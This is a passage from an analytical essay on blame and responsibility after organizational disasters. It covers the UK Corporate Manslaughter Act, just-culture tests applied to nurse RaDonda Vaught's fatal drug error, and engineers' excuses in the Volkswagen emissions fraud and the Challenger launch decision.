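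Another way around the problem is to convict the organization without first finding a guilty individual. English courts used to convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty of it. This rule allowed convictions of small firms whose owners gave all the orders, but almost never of large ones.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. Managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and prosecutors then dropped the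 case against the other two.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced the old test. An organization is now guilty if the way it managed or organized its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in that breach, but the failings can be spread among several people. Juries may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organization encouraged the failure. That wording is close to a legal definition of bad safety culture, and such evidence counts against the organization rather than its workers.

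Courts have convicted a few dozen organizations under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 since it came into force in 2008. Almost all were small or medium-sized firms, and none was on the scale of BP or Boeing. Prosecutors could probably have convicted many of these smaller firms under the old law. The Act still requires evidence about senior management, which is easier to gather in a small firm.

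The Act does not punish senior individuals, because it rules out convicting anyone for helping an organization commit the offence. Prosecutors must charge directors separately, either with manslaughter or under health and safety law, where neglect can be enough to convict a director. A company can then offer to plead guilty in exchange for prosecutors dropping the charges against its directors. When the manufacturer Lion Steel pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter in 2012, after a worker fell through a roof, prosecutors dropped the remaining charges against its directors.

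The Act has not kept lower-level staff out of court either. In 2025, a London jury returned verdicts over the death of Alice Figueiredo, a 22-year-old patient who died on a psychiatric ward. It acquitted the hospital trust of corporate manslaughter and the ward manager of gross negligence manslaughter, but convicted both under health and safety law. No one above the ward manager stood trial.

### Were the people who were charged or dismissed innocent?

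Low-ranking employees can still be at fault. The Texas City operators left the valve shut, and BP found that staff at the unit failed to sound the evacuation alarm. Some Wells Fargo employees knowingly opened accounts in the names of customers who had not asked for them. Vidrine admitted to negligence. An acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove a particular crime, so Forkner's jury did not have to decide whether he should have told the FAA more.

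A guilty person can still be a scapegoat, and Texas City looks like a fairly strong example. The dismissed workers had instruments that gave false readings, were short-staffed and had gone a month without a day off, while the people responsible for those conditions had received written warnings for years. Forkner was plausibly a scapegoat too, since he was the only person tried over an aircraft that hundreds of people had designed and approved. For Wells Fargo's branch staff, the strength of the case varies by person. An employee who forged signatures to win a bonus had much more control than one who was about to lose her job over an impossible target.

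Famous cases can't show how often this happens. People remember Texas City and the 737 MAX partly because the contrast between the pilot or operator and the executives was so sharp. Starting with Blankenship would give a different impression, while adding Volkswagen's emissions fraud, for which American courts imprisoned an engineer and a manager, would support the original pattern. The five cases are also nearly all American, although the Chernobyl trial, in which no one above plant level was tried, suggests that the pattern isn't limited to American law or private companies.

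A fair estimate would need a list of all disasters above a certain size, the rank of everyone dismissed or charged, and some measure of what each person knew and controlled. Garrett's data come closest, but he starts from companies that settled and doesn't count dismissals. Dismissals matter more than prosecutions to most frontline workers, because a company can dismiss someone within weeks, on much less evidence than a court would require.

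An organization's size may explain who is prosecuted better than rank does. In a small building firm, the director who skimped on scaffolding often chose it himself and visited the site on the morning of the accident, so a prosecutor can prove what he knew. In a company with 100,000 employees, the person who decides how much to spend on safety may never see the equipment. If this is the main reason senior people escape prosecution, harsher penalties for executives will make little difference unless the law also requires them to find out about dangers and record what they learn.

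## When is it fair and useful to punish the person at the sharp end?

Some of the people who are charged or fired deserve it, so an organization needs a way to identify them. Many try to do this with a "just culture" policy, which protects honest error from punishment but penalizes reckless or malicious conduct. James Reason set out the best-known procedure in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book on organizational accidents. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, has published a version of it called *Decision making chart*.

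### Reason's questions

Several people may have done something unsafe before an accident, and one person may have done several unsafe things. Reason takes each act separately and asks:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was probably sabotage, and a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorized drugs? Doing so for pleasure is highly culpable. Taking medicine for an illness is less so.
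3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may have been reckless. If not, the organization induced the violation.
4. Would a similarly qualified colleague have done the same? Reason takes this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, the error is blameless. If it is no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience, and considers negligence only if there are none.
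5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history doesn't make the latest error more blameworthy, but the person may need training or a different job.

Reason applies this to the technician whose loose wire caused the Clapham Junction crash. A properly trained colleague would have worked differently, so the technician fails the substitution test. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him properly, so Reason blames the system. For the operator at the packaging plant, the third question matters most. She knowingly broke a rule, but the company induced the violation by setting a quota that made the rule unworkable.

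Reason thinks sabotage and recreational drug use deserve severe sanctions, while errors that a colleague would also have made deserve none. A wide grey area of possible recklessness and negligence lies between them, and it even includes violations that the organization induced. He thinks perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but he bases this on experience and offers no count, so the figure is about as trustworthy as Heinrich's 88%.

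### The death of Charlene Murphey

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was in Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville with bleeding in the brain. She was alert and waiting for a scan, but she was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The pharmacy approved the order at 2:49 p.m., according to *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

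Ten minutes later a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an automated drug cabinet and used its "override" function, which releases drugs that a pharmacist hasn't reviewed. She typed "VE". The cabinet defaulted to generic names, so it listed vecuronium but not Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Vaught chose the first drug on the list, although a red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders.

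Vecuronium comes as a powder, so Vaught had to mix it. She read the directions on the back of the vial but did not check the name again. After the injection she left Murphey with a radiology technician and went to another job in the emergency department. At 3:29 an emergency call went out. A team restored Murphey's pulse, but she died. When a colleague showed Vaught that the drug was vecuronium, she immediately told the doctors that it was her mistake.

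The hospital dismissed her eight days later (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024, *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*). A hospital official told the CMS inspectors that staff had been open with the family from early on about an error that probably affected Murphey's breathing. But the television station WBIR reported that a Vanderbilt doctor had apparently told the county medical examiner's office that Murphey died of bleeding and that any medication error was "hearsay".

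CMS inspected the hospital ten months after the death, and only after a complaint. It found that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes. The hospital's policy on high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm when used in error, gave no guidance on monitoring patients after they received one. Radiology did not yet have barcode scanning, which checks a drug against the patient's order. The findings put the hospital's Medicare payments at risk. These made up about a fifth of its revenue, according to KSDK's *A nurse's error at Vanderbilt killed a patient*. CMS accepted a plan of correction on 29 November, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

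Prosecutors charged Vaught alone. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The prosecution argued that she had overlooked several warning signs, including the powder, and had used the override to bypass a safeguard. Prosecutors called the case an indictment of one careless nurse, not of nursing, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. The defence argued mainly that an honest mistake should not be a crime.

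Vaught faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation and agreed to clear the conviction if she completed it. The judge took into account that Vaught had not meant to break the law, according to *RaDonda Vaught gets 3 years probation for fatal medication error* in Becker's Hospital Review. She had already lost her nursing licence.

### Applying the questions to Vaught

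The case against Vaught did not rest on intent or impairment, so the first two questions don't count against her. The other questions need a separate answer for each of four acts: using the override, choosing the drug, not checking the vial, and leaving the patient.

The override looks like the clearest violation because the screen warned her and the order wasn't urgent. But nurses told KFF Health News that overrides are routine at many hospitals, and the pharmacy had already approved the drug she thought she was taking. The override was dangerous because it gave her access to drugs nobody had ordered for Murphey. If Vanderbilt's managers tolerated routine overrides, they shared responsibility for this one.

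The cabinet's design made it easy to choose vecuronium by mistake. Manufacturers have since changed the design. According to EBSCO, one made a five-letter search standard in 2022 and another offers it as an option. With a five-letter search, a nurse who types "VERSE" will not see vecuronium.

Leaving Murphey is harder to classify. The hospital's drug policies did not cover how to monitor her, but a standard nursing manual instructed nurses to watch for a reaction. The hospital also said a separate procedure required continuous observation during sedation.

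The strongest charge against Vaught is that she didn't check that the vial held the right drug. Hospital policy required nurses to do this, and nothing made it impractical. She was holding the vial and reading it.

Whether a colleague would have made the same error can have different answers depending on how the question is worded. Reason first asks whether a substitute would be likely to behave any differently. He then suggests asking colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have made a similar error. Suppose one nurse in ten would have missed the name. Vaught fails the first version because a substitute would probably have caught it, but she passes the second because no honest nurse could be sure that she would have. Nurses outside the courthouse who said "It could have been me" were in effect answering the second version, while the prosecutors' argument about warning signs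 fits the first.

The first version seems better for judging fault, since almost nobody can be sure of never making a mistake. Under that version, Vaught's failure to check the vial was possibly negligent, which puts it in Reason's grey area. The jury also found negligence rather than recklessness. But Reason points out that negligence has historically been handled by civil law and is far less culpable than recklessness. An employer could reasonably have stopped Vaught from giving drugs unsupervised. Once she had lost her licence, a conviction did little more to protect patients, so it can only be justified as retribution or by its effect on other nurses.

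### Does punishment stop people from reporting errors?

After the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people, the editor of an aviation magazine supported prosecuting the maintenance company's staff. He wanted "some fear that not doing one's job correctly could lead to prosecution". In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) quotes him and replies that such threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them.

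Dekker's most striking number comes from the Netherlands, where incident reports fell by 50% after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. He takes this before-and-after figure from an article in a controllers' magazine and mentions no comparison group. In New Zealand, investigators gave prosecutors the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash, and pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights. This is evidence of behavior as well as stated fears, though Dekker doesn't say how many pilots did it.

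Two aviation schemes that promised leniency received many reports, which is evidence that leniency encourages reporting. An American scheme run by NASA averaged about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, the rate of safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number describing severe or high risks fell by two-thirds in two years. Reason credits the rules on discipline, but both schemes also gave pilots quick feedback, and any new scheme may grow as people hear about it.

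The American promise is also limited to inadvertent violations, and it excludes accidents and crimes. Such a rule would not have protected a nurse in Vaught's position, because her patient died. So the success of these schemes supports protecting people who report near misses, but it doesn't show that fatal errors need the same immunity.

Most of the evidence from nursing concerns attitudes. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022, just after the verdict. All eight agreed that the publicity might affect whether nurses report errors promptly. Interviews with eight volunteers, some recruited by other participants, can explain why a nurse might keep quiet, but they can't show how many do. The study also has no interviews from before the trial.

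Larger surveys find plenty of fear but don't isolate the effect of prosecution. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, 53% agreed that they would rather not report an error than be blamed for it, and 52% feared judicial consequences. Bahadori, Ravangard and colleagues (2013), in *The Factors Affecting the Refusal of Reporting on Medication Errors*, surveyed all 100 nurses on the wards of an Iranian hospital and found that the most important reasons for not reporting had to do with management. In Washington State, about a decade before Vaught's trial, nearly a third of nurses in a union survey were hesitant to report errors, so her conviction can't explain all the fear researchers found after it.

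Punishment by employers is far more common than prosecution and may matter more. The American carpenters' survey, which linked such discipline to less reporting, is consistent with this.

Dekker's claim that prosecution doesn't deter errors also needs qualifying, because people can choose whether to use an override, even though they can't choose not to misread a label. The prosecution changed the behaviour of one travel nurse, who told KFF Health News that after the trial she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. Whether this makes patients safer depends on how many wrong drugs it prevents and how many urgent ones it delays, and nobody seems to have measured either.

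More reports don't guarantee fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish study in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. After workers were trained to recognize incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents were just as frequent. Someone still has to act on what people report, and some mistakes go unreported. Dekker tells of an anaesthetist who gave a patient a second dose of a paralysing drug instead of its antidote, because the two vials had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. The anaesthetist's colleagues had all made the same mistake, and none had spoken up.

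### Why organizations choose a scapegoat

Blaming individuals can deprive an organization of information, but the sociologist Catino (2023) argues in *Scapegoating* that it is often a rational way to limit damage. After an accident or scandal, an organization faces legal penalties, lost reputation and the cost of repairs. It can accept responsibility and pay for changes, or transfer the blame to someone directly involved. Punishing that person makes the problem look solved, so the organization can put off the changes. In the chapter *The Scapegoat as an Instrument of Organizational Rationality*, Catino adds that managers also benefit personally, because their reputations would suffer if the organization were blamed.

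Catino argues that organizations create a scapegoat by exaggerating the responsibility of someone who really did contribute to the event, because blaming someone unconnected with it would not be credible. His main example is the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that hit a rock off the Italian island of Giglio in January 2012, killing 32 people. Courts and the press blamed the captain almost exclusively. Catino agrees that the captain played an important part, but argues that sailing close to shore as a salute was an established practice that people had praised. The investigations covered events only from about three hours before the ship foundered, so they left out the years in which the practice had come to seem normal.

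The theory fits Vaught's case only in part. The hospital dismissed her, and a conviction made the death look like one nurse's failure. But the hospital also removed vecuronium from the override list about two months after the death, well before the inspection, and the district attorney, not the hospital, brought the charges. The "hearsay" remark to the medical examiner suggests a strategy of keeping the error quiet, which is not one of Catino's two choices. Catino allows for outsiders who help create a scapegoat, so the hospital need not have planned the outcome. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove.

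### Who gets to draw the line?

Dekker's main objection to just culture is that it depends on a line between culpable and blameless acts that nobody can find by looking at the act itself. He argues that culpability is a judgement people make afterwards, and each of Reason's questions calls for another judgement. Calling something a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong, though workers often have to adapt rules to get the job done. Dekker therefore thinks who draws the line matters more than where it is.

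His example is a surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. One could also describe the deaths as a failure to check the skills of doctors from abroad, or as poor management by a hospital that gave the surgeon medical students as assistants. Each description leads to a different remedy, so whoever chooses the description largely decides who has to change.

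The objection is strong when the person judging has something to lose. A hospital manager who rules that a nurse was reckless may spare the hospital from having to buy new equipment. Dekker recognizes that the alternative judges have interests too. A prosecutor inside the regulator would understand the industry, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident through poor oversight. A professional board may sacrifice a member to keep the courts out of its affairs.

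Some lines are still better than others, because people can judge well or badly. A verdict that Vaught intended to kill Murphey, for example, would have been false. Dekker accepts that such judgements are possible. He and Reason are closer in practice than in theory, since Reason wants a "jury" of the worker's peers to apply the substitution test and Dekker wants peers involved in deciding what happens to the worker. Dekker also wants a separate safety department, rather than the worker's own manager, to handle incidents. Reason mentions a similar compromise at some American airlines, where disciplinary boards used a structured method that the machinists' union supported.

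### What victims can ask for

A policy of never blaming anyone would avoid having to decide which acts deserve blame, but it could leave injured people with no one accountable to them. Murphey's son said that his mother would have forgiven Vaught, but his father, who visited her grave three or four times a week, wanted the maximum sentence.

Dekker replies that "blame-free" does not mean "accountability-free". People can be accountable by explaining what happened and taking responsibility for making changes. He adds that blame may make them less accountable, because they will disclose less. This answers the objection that nobody would have to do anything, but not the widower's demand, which was about the wrong already done. Dekker also admits that rules protecting incident reports can keep information from patients and their families.

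An organization is still responsible for an error when the worker isn't punished. A hospital can admit the error, compensate the family and show them what it has changed without punishing anyone. A family that learns the truth only because someone complained to a regulator has good reason to distrust a hospital's promise to learn from mistakes. Kentucky's 2024 law, which Vaught's case helped to prompt, gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintended harm, with exceptions for misconduct such as wilful or malicious acts. Whether the law leaves families worse off will depend partly on how open hospitals are with them.

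Reason rejects a blanket amnesty on different grounds. Frontline workers usually know which colleagues habitually break rules, and they are the first people those colleagues endanger. If managers do nothing, the other workers lose confidence in the whole system.

### The same questions for a budget decision

Reason's procedure could in principle apply to anyone whose act contributed to an accident. But it begins with an "unsafe act", a term investigators seldom use for budget decisions.

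Suppose a hospital's radiology department gives 10,000 injections a year. Barcode scanners would cost $200,000. The chief pharmacist warns the finance director that one injection in 50,000 will cause serious harm because it contains the wrong drug, and that scanners would prevent three-quarters of these cases. The director delays the purchase for two years. In that time the department gives 20,000 injections without scanners, so the expected number of preventable serious injuries is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about one in four. In the second year a nurse picks up the wrong vial, and a patient dies.

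| Question | The nurse | The finance director |
|---|---|---|
| Did they intend the act? | No, she meant to give another drug | Yes, but not the harm |
| Had they taken alcohol or drugs? | No | No |
| Did they knowingly break a workable rule? | No | No, because no rule set a date for buying scanners |
| Would a colleague have done the same? | Perhaps not | Probably, since other hospitals delay too |
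| Result | Possibly negligent | Blameless |

The director is judged less harshly than the nurse, although he had a written warning and months to think, and the nurse had a few seconds. He broke no rule partly because people in his position write the rules. He passes the substitution test because his decision was normal. An error that many nurses make suggests a bad design that somebody above them could fix. When many finance directors make the same cut, they may be under pressure from owners or governments, or they may share a bad habit, and the test doesn't show which.

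A fairer version would ask what the director knew, whether he had the power to decide otherwise and whether the risk was justified. Reason quotes a legal textbook that helps with the last question by weighing the probability of harm against the social value of the activity. If the director spent the $200,000 on night nurses who would probably prevent more than 0.3 serious injuries, the delay was defensible even though a patient died. If he spent it on a new lobby, he knowingly risked patients' lives for very little benefit, which is closer to recklessness than anything the nurse did.

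The question about history would also change when asked about the director. A nurse's earlier slips may show only that she is absent-minded, but earlier reports of mix-ups that the director received show that he knew about the danger, so they should count towards his blame.

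## How responsible are engineers and researchers inside a flawed organization?

The finance director who delayed the barcode scanners is an easy case in one respect, because in the example he made the whole decision himself. In a real hospital, the pharmacist might have sent a vague warning, a committee might have approved the budget without reading it, and the IT department might have wanted to wait for a new network. Each could then blame the others. Engineers and researchers are often in a similar position. They usually know more about the hazard than executives do and have more say over the design than frontline workers, but somebody else makes the final decision.

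### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected two common answers. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known about or prevented. The collective answer is to blame the whole group, which treats the official who wrote the policy much like the one who filed it. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the result, and did so willingly and knowing what they were doing.

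An engineer is responsible for a harm when all four of these conditions hold. She contributed to the harm, by acting or by failing to act. She knew about the danger, or should have known. She had some control over what happened. And she had a reasonable alternative, meaning one that didn't require a sacrifice nobody could fairly demand of her.

Some philosophers think a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that this conclusion is too quick. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility "void", where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility at the packaging plant is fragmented. The designer is responsible for the switch, the managers for the quota and the supervisor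 for months of silence, so there is no void even though nobody is responsible for everything that led to the crushed hand.

Engineers offer four excuses more than any others, and each denies one or more of these conditions.

### "I was told to"

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, could have said this with some truth. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, the company "tasked" him with making cheating software work.

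Liang admitted the details in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which he signed in 2016. In about 2006 he and his colleagues began designing a new diesel engine, and realized it could not satisfy both customers and the stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a standard driving pattern. Their software, known as a "defeat device", detected the pattern and kept emissions within the limits. On the road it cut back the emission controls, and the cars sometimes gave off 40 times the permitted amount.

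The excuse assumes that a superior gave the order and that an order moves responsibility from the person who carries it out to the person who gave it. The first assumption is in dispute at Volkswagen. At a later trial in Braunschweig, Germany, engineers said that managers had imposed the cheating "from above" over their objections, according to heise's *Emissions fraud*. The managers said they had only told the engineers to solve the "problems" and had never insisted on illegal methods. Both sides could be telling the truth. A manager who demands an engine that nobody can build legally, and doesn't ask how it passed the test, makes fraud likely without ordering it, just as the carton quota made the magnet likely.

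The second premise is true only under certain conditions. An order can excuse someone if it comes with a threat so severe that they can't reasonably be expected to refuse. It can also excuse an engineer who has good reason to trust her manager about something she can't check, such as whether the company's lawyers have approved a setting.

Neither condition seems to have applied to Liang. He understood that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would not certify the cars if it knew about the software. In March 2007 he attended a meeting where his colleagues described the emission controls to EPA staff in detail but left out the software. He might have lost his job after more than 20 years with the company if he had refused to take part. That would have been a serious loss, but many people would still expect him to accept it rather than deceive a regulator for years.

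Liang also had later chances to stop, and an order from 2006 explains little of what he did then. As the cars aged, their emission controls needed more warranty repairs than usual, and some of his colleagues suspected the cars were staying in test mode too long. Liang helped refine the software so the cars would leave test mode sooner. When an independent study in 2014 found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests, he joined discussions about how to answer the regulators without revealing the reason.

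### Who else answered for the Volkswagen fraud

In 2017, a judge sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Prosecutors had suggested three years and $20,000 because he had cooperated, but the judge wanted to send a message to others, according to the BBC's *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*.

When Liang pleaded guilty, The Register's *VW Dieselgate engineer sings like a canary* (2016) reported that Volkswagen executives had at first blamed the cheating on a "couple of software engineers". Liang was guilty, but the executives were still scapegoating, because the fraud had lasted about a decade and involved people well above him.

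German courts took much longer to reach those people. In 2023 Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, admitted fraud by negligence and received a fine and a suspended sentence, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). In May 2025 the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, got four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, got two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences.

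The convicted men saw themselves as scapegoats, and an industry analyst quoted by Fortune used the same word. The complaint is fair in that the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, was not tried with them. The court had separated his case because of his health, and it suspended his trial in October 2024, soon after it began. He denies the charges and, according to heise, has described himself as an innocent victim of his employees. But "scapegoat" is an odd description of Hadler, who ran the department that developed the engines.

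On 24 November 2026 the same court opened its fifth and last large trial over the fraud, against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors allege, among other things, that the defendants knew about the software and failed to stop the company from making and selling the cars, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. The four men convicted in 2025 are still appealing. Brahmann (2026), in *VW-Dieselskandal*, wrote that the trials show that responsibility for the scandal is still unresolved 11 years after it became public.

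### "My part was small"

Each person who contributes to a wrong can be fully to blame for it, as when two people rob a shop together. So an engineer who wrote one function of the software may bear more than a tiny share of the blame, even though hundreds of people must have worked on the engine. And even if blame did divide among contributors, the shares could be large. Volkswagen sold about 500,000 of these cars in the United States, so if 50 people had shared the fraud equally, each would still be responsible for 10,000 cars.

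In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gave the best-known explanation of why someone who plays a small part in a harm can bear real responsibility for it. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz challenges the common-sense assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. If both assumptions were right, a large group could do something terrible and every member could truthfully deny responsibility.

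Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the fires would have been about as deadly without any one of them. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, each airman is accountable for what they did together because he intentionally did his part in it, regardless of how much difference he made.

The principle fits Liang easily, since he meant the software to deceive regulators. It is harder to apply to an engineer who knows about the software, does some routine work on it for her salary and doesn't care whether the deception succeeds. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, accepts Kutz's principle as a starting point but would extend it to anyone who knowingly takes part. That seems right, because otherwise the engineer could escape blame by not caring about the outcome.

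In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) has the opposite worry. He argues that the leading theories of this kind fail to explain why someone who takes part in a group's wrongdoing should also answer for what other members did. Liang may have agreed to deceive the EPA, but it isn't obvious that this makes him responsible for a lie that a colleague told a customer without his knowledge.

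This objection does little to reduce the blame on Liang, who contributed a lot himself, but it does help people who played minor roles in a project. It is also compatible with part of Kutz's view. Knowingly joining a fraud can be wrong however little difference it makes, while how much of the outcome a person is responsible for can still depend on what she did and could foresee.

### "Someone else would have done it"

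The premises here are that the company would have found a replacement, and that people are responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them.

The second premise would excuse too many people. Suppose a company needs three signatures to release a dangerous product, and five engineers sign. No single signature was necessary, because four would have remained without it, so by this premise none of the five is responsible. Philosophers avoid that result with a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Any three signatures were sufficient, and each engineer's signature was necessary to a set of three that included hers, so all five helped cause the release. Braham and van Hees use a test of this kind, and also ask whether the person had a chance to avoid contributing.

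The first premise, that someone else would have written the cheating software, is often true, but it only applies to refusing. Suppose six engineers are able to write the software, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. All six will refuse only about once in 16,000 times, so the company will almost certainly get its software. If each instead has a one-in-five chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The company can replace an engineer who refuses, but it can't undo a report to the regulator. The premise is therefore a poor excuse for not reporting the software.

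Real engineers also influence one another, which the calculation leaves out. If one engineer's refusal makes the next one easier, engineers may be able to stop a project together that none of them could stop alone. Roth (2020) argues in *Collective Responsibility and Entitlement to Collective Reasons for Action* that a person can act on a reason that belongs to the group, even if her own contribution makes little or no difference. On that view, an engineer can refuse because the team ought to refuse, without first proving that her refusal would stop the project.

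"Someone else would do it" is more convincing as a reason for staying. An engineer might remain on a risky project because her replacement would be less careful. That can be a good reason, but it is also convenient, so after a year she should be able to name something she has made safer.

### "I raised it and was overruled"

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal.

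Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had worried about this joint for a year. In January 1985 he inspected the hardware from the coldest launch yet and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past a seal, he recalled in *Telecon Meeting*. That July he wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, warning of a catastrophe and asking for a team to work on the joint. The company set one up, but he found its progress slow and managers inattentive, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*.

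On 27 January, with a low of 18°F (−8°C) forecast for the night, Boisjoly and his colleagues spent the day persuading their managers to oppose the launch. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on that earlier cold flight. NASA managers challenged him, and Thiokol's side paused the call to confer. One of Lund's superiors told him to put on his "management hat" (The Public's Radio, *40 years after Challenger*). Lund then changed his vote, and Thiokol approved the launch over its engineers' objections.

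Someone who uses this excuse claims that she told the right people, that they understood the danger when they overruled her, and that her duty ended there. Boisjoly could make the first claim in good faith, but the second turned out to be false. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision did not know about the 53-degree recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

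A phone call to the right person might therefore have saved the crew. But Boisjoly had little reason to think one was necessary. According to the Online Ethics Center, even Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, learned only at the launch that a NASA manager had not passed on the engineers' concerns.

The engineers could also have made a stronger case. Their charts focused on flights with damaged seals, one of them at 75°F, so temperature did not look very important. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern clearer, because all four flights with O-rings below 65°F had shown heat damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. But the engineers had only hours to prepare and gave the right advice, so it would be harsh to blame them for their charts.

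Boisjoly has about as strong a claim to this excuse as anyone could. He warned his superiors early and in writing, argued until they stopped listening and took no part in approving the launch. Lund can't use it, because he had the authority to withhold his approval. He gave it under pressure from his company's largest customer for the boosters, but he had opposed the launch earlier that evening, which showed that he was able to refuse.

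### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

How much blame Lund and the NASA managers deserve depends partly on what they believed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's habit of flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette. On this view, the managers knew they were risking lives and went ahead because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely.

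The sociologist Diane Vaughan started out looking for misconduct of this kind, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she found that managers had followed NASA's rules throughout, including the rules for waiving a requirement. She described instead a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. They analysed it and decided that the margin of safety was sufficient, and the next flight went well. After that, slightly worse damage seemed acceptable by comparison.

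The engineers had taken part in this process. Thiokol's staff had certified the joint as an acceptable risk for flight after flight. Boisjoly's letter in July 1985 asked for a team to fix it but did not ask for NASA to stop flying.

A person who knowingly gambles with lives is reckless, but someone who has come to see a growing danger as normal is sincerely mistaken, and a just-culture policy would probably treat that as negligence at most. Vaughan's account explains 1981 to 1985 better than a knowing gamble does, because managers who expected to lose a shuttle would have had every reason to stop, if only to protect their own programme.

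Vaughan's account is less convincing about the evening before the Challenger launch. By then the people who knew the seals best had advised against launching. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers were demanding solid data, as they always did, and that the engineers' data looked weak. That may explain how NASA's managers acted, but Lund had found the same data persuasive a few hours earlier. He told the Presidential Commission that his side had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe. Lund was an experienced engineer and could have noticed that the burden of proof had changed, whatever his colleagues had come to regard as normal.

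### What professional codes demand

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount" the safety of the public. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, which also applies to members in AI research, states that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders fail to act on a risk, but that careless reports can themselves do harm.

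These codes have limited force. A professional society can expel a member, but many engineers never join one. Most American states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence, so a state board has no licence to revoke.

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed stricter conditions for going outside the company. An employee may do so if the company threatens the public with serious harm and she has raised the problem with her superior and through the other internal channels. She *must* do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial person, and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

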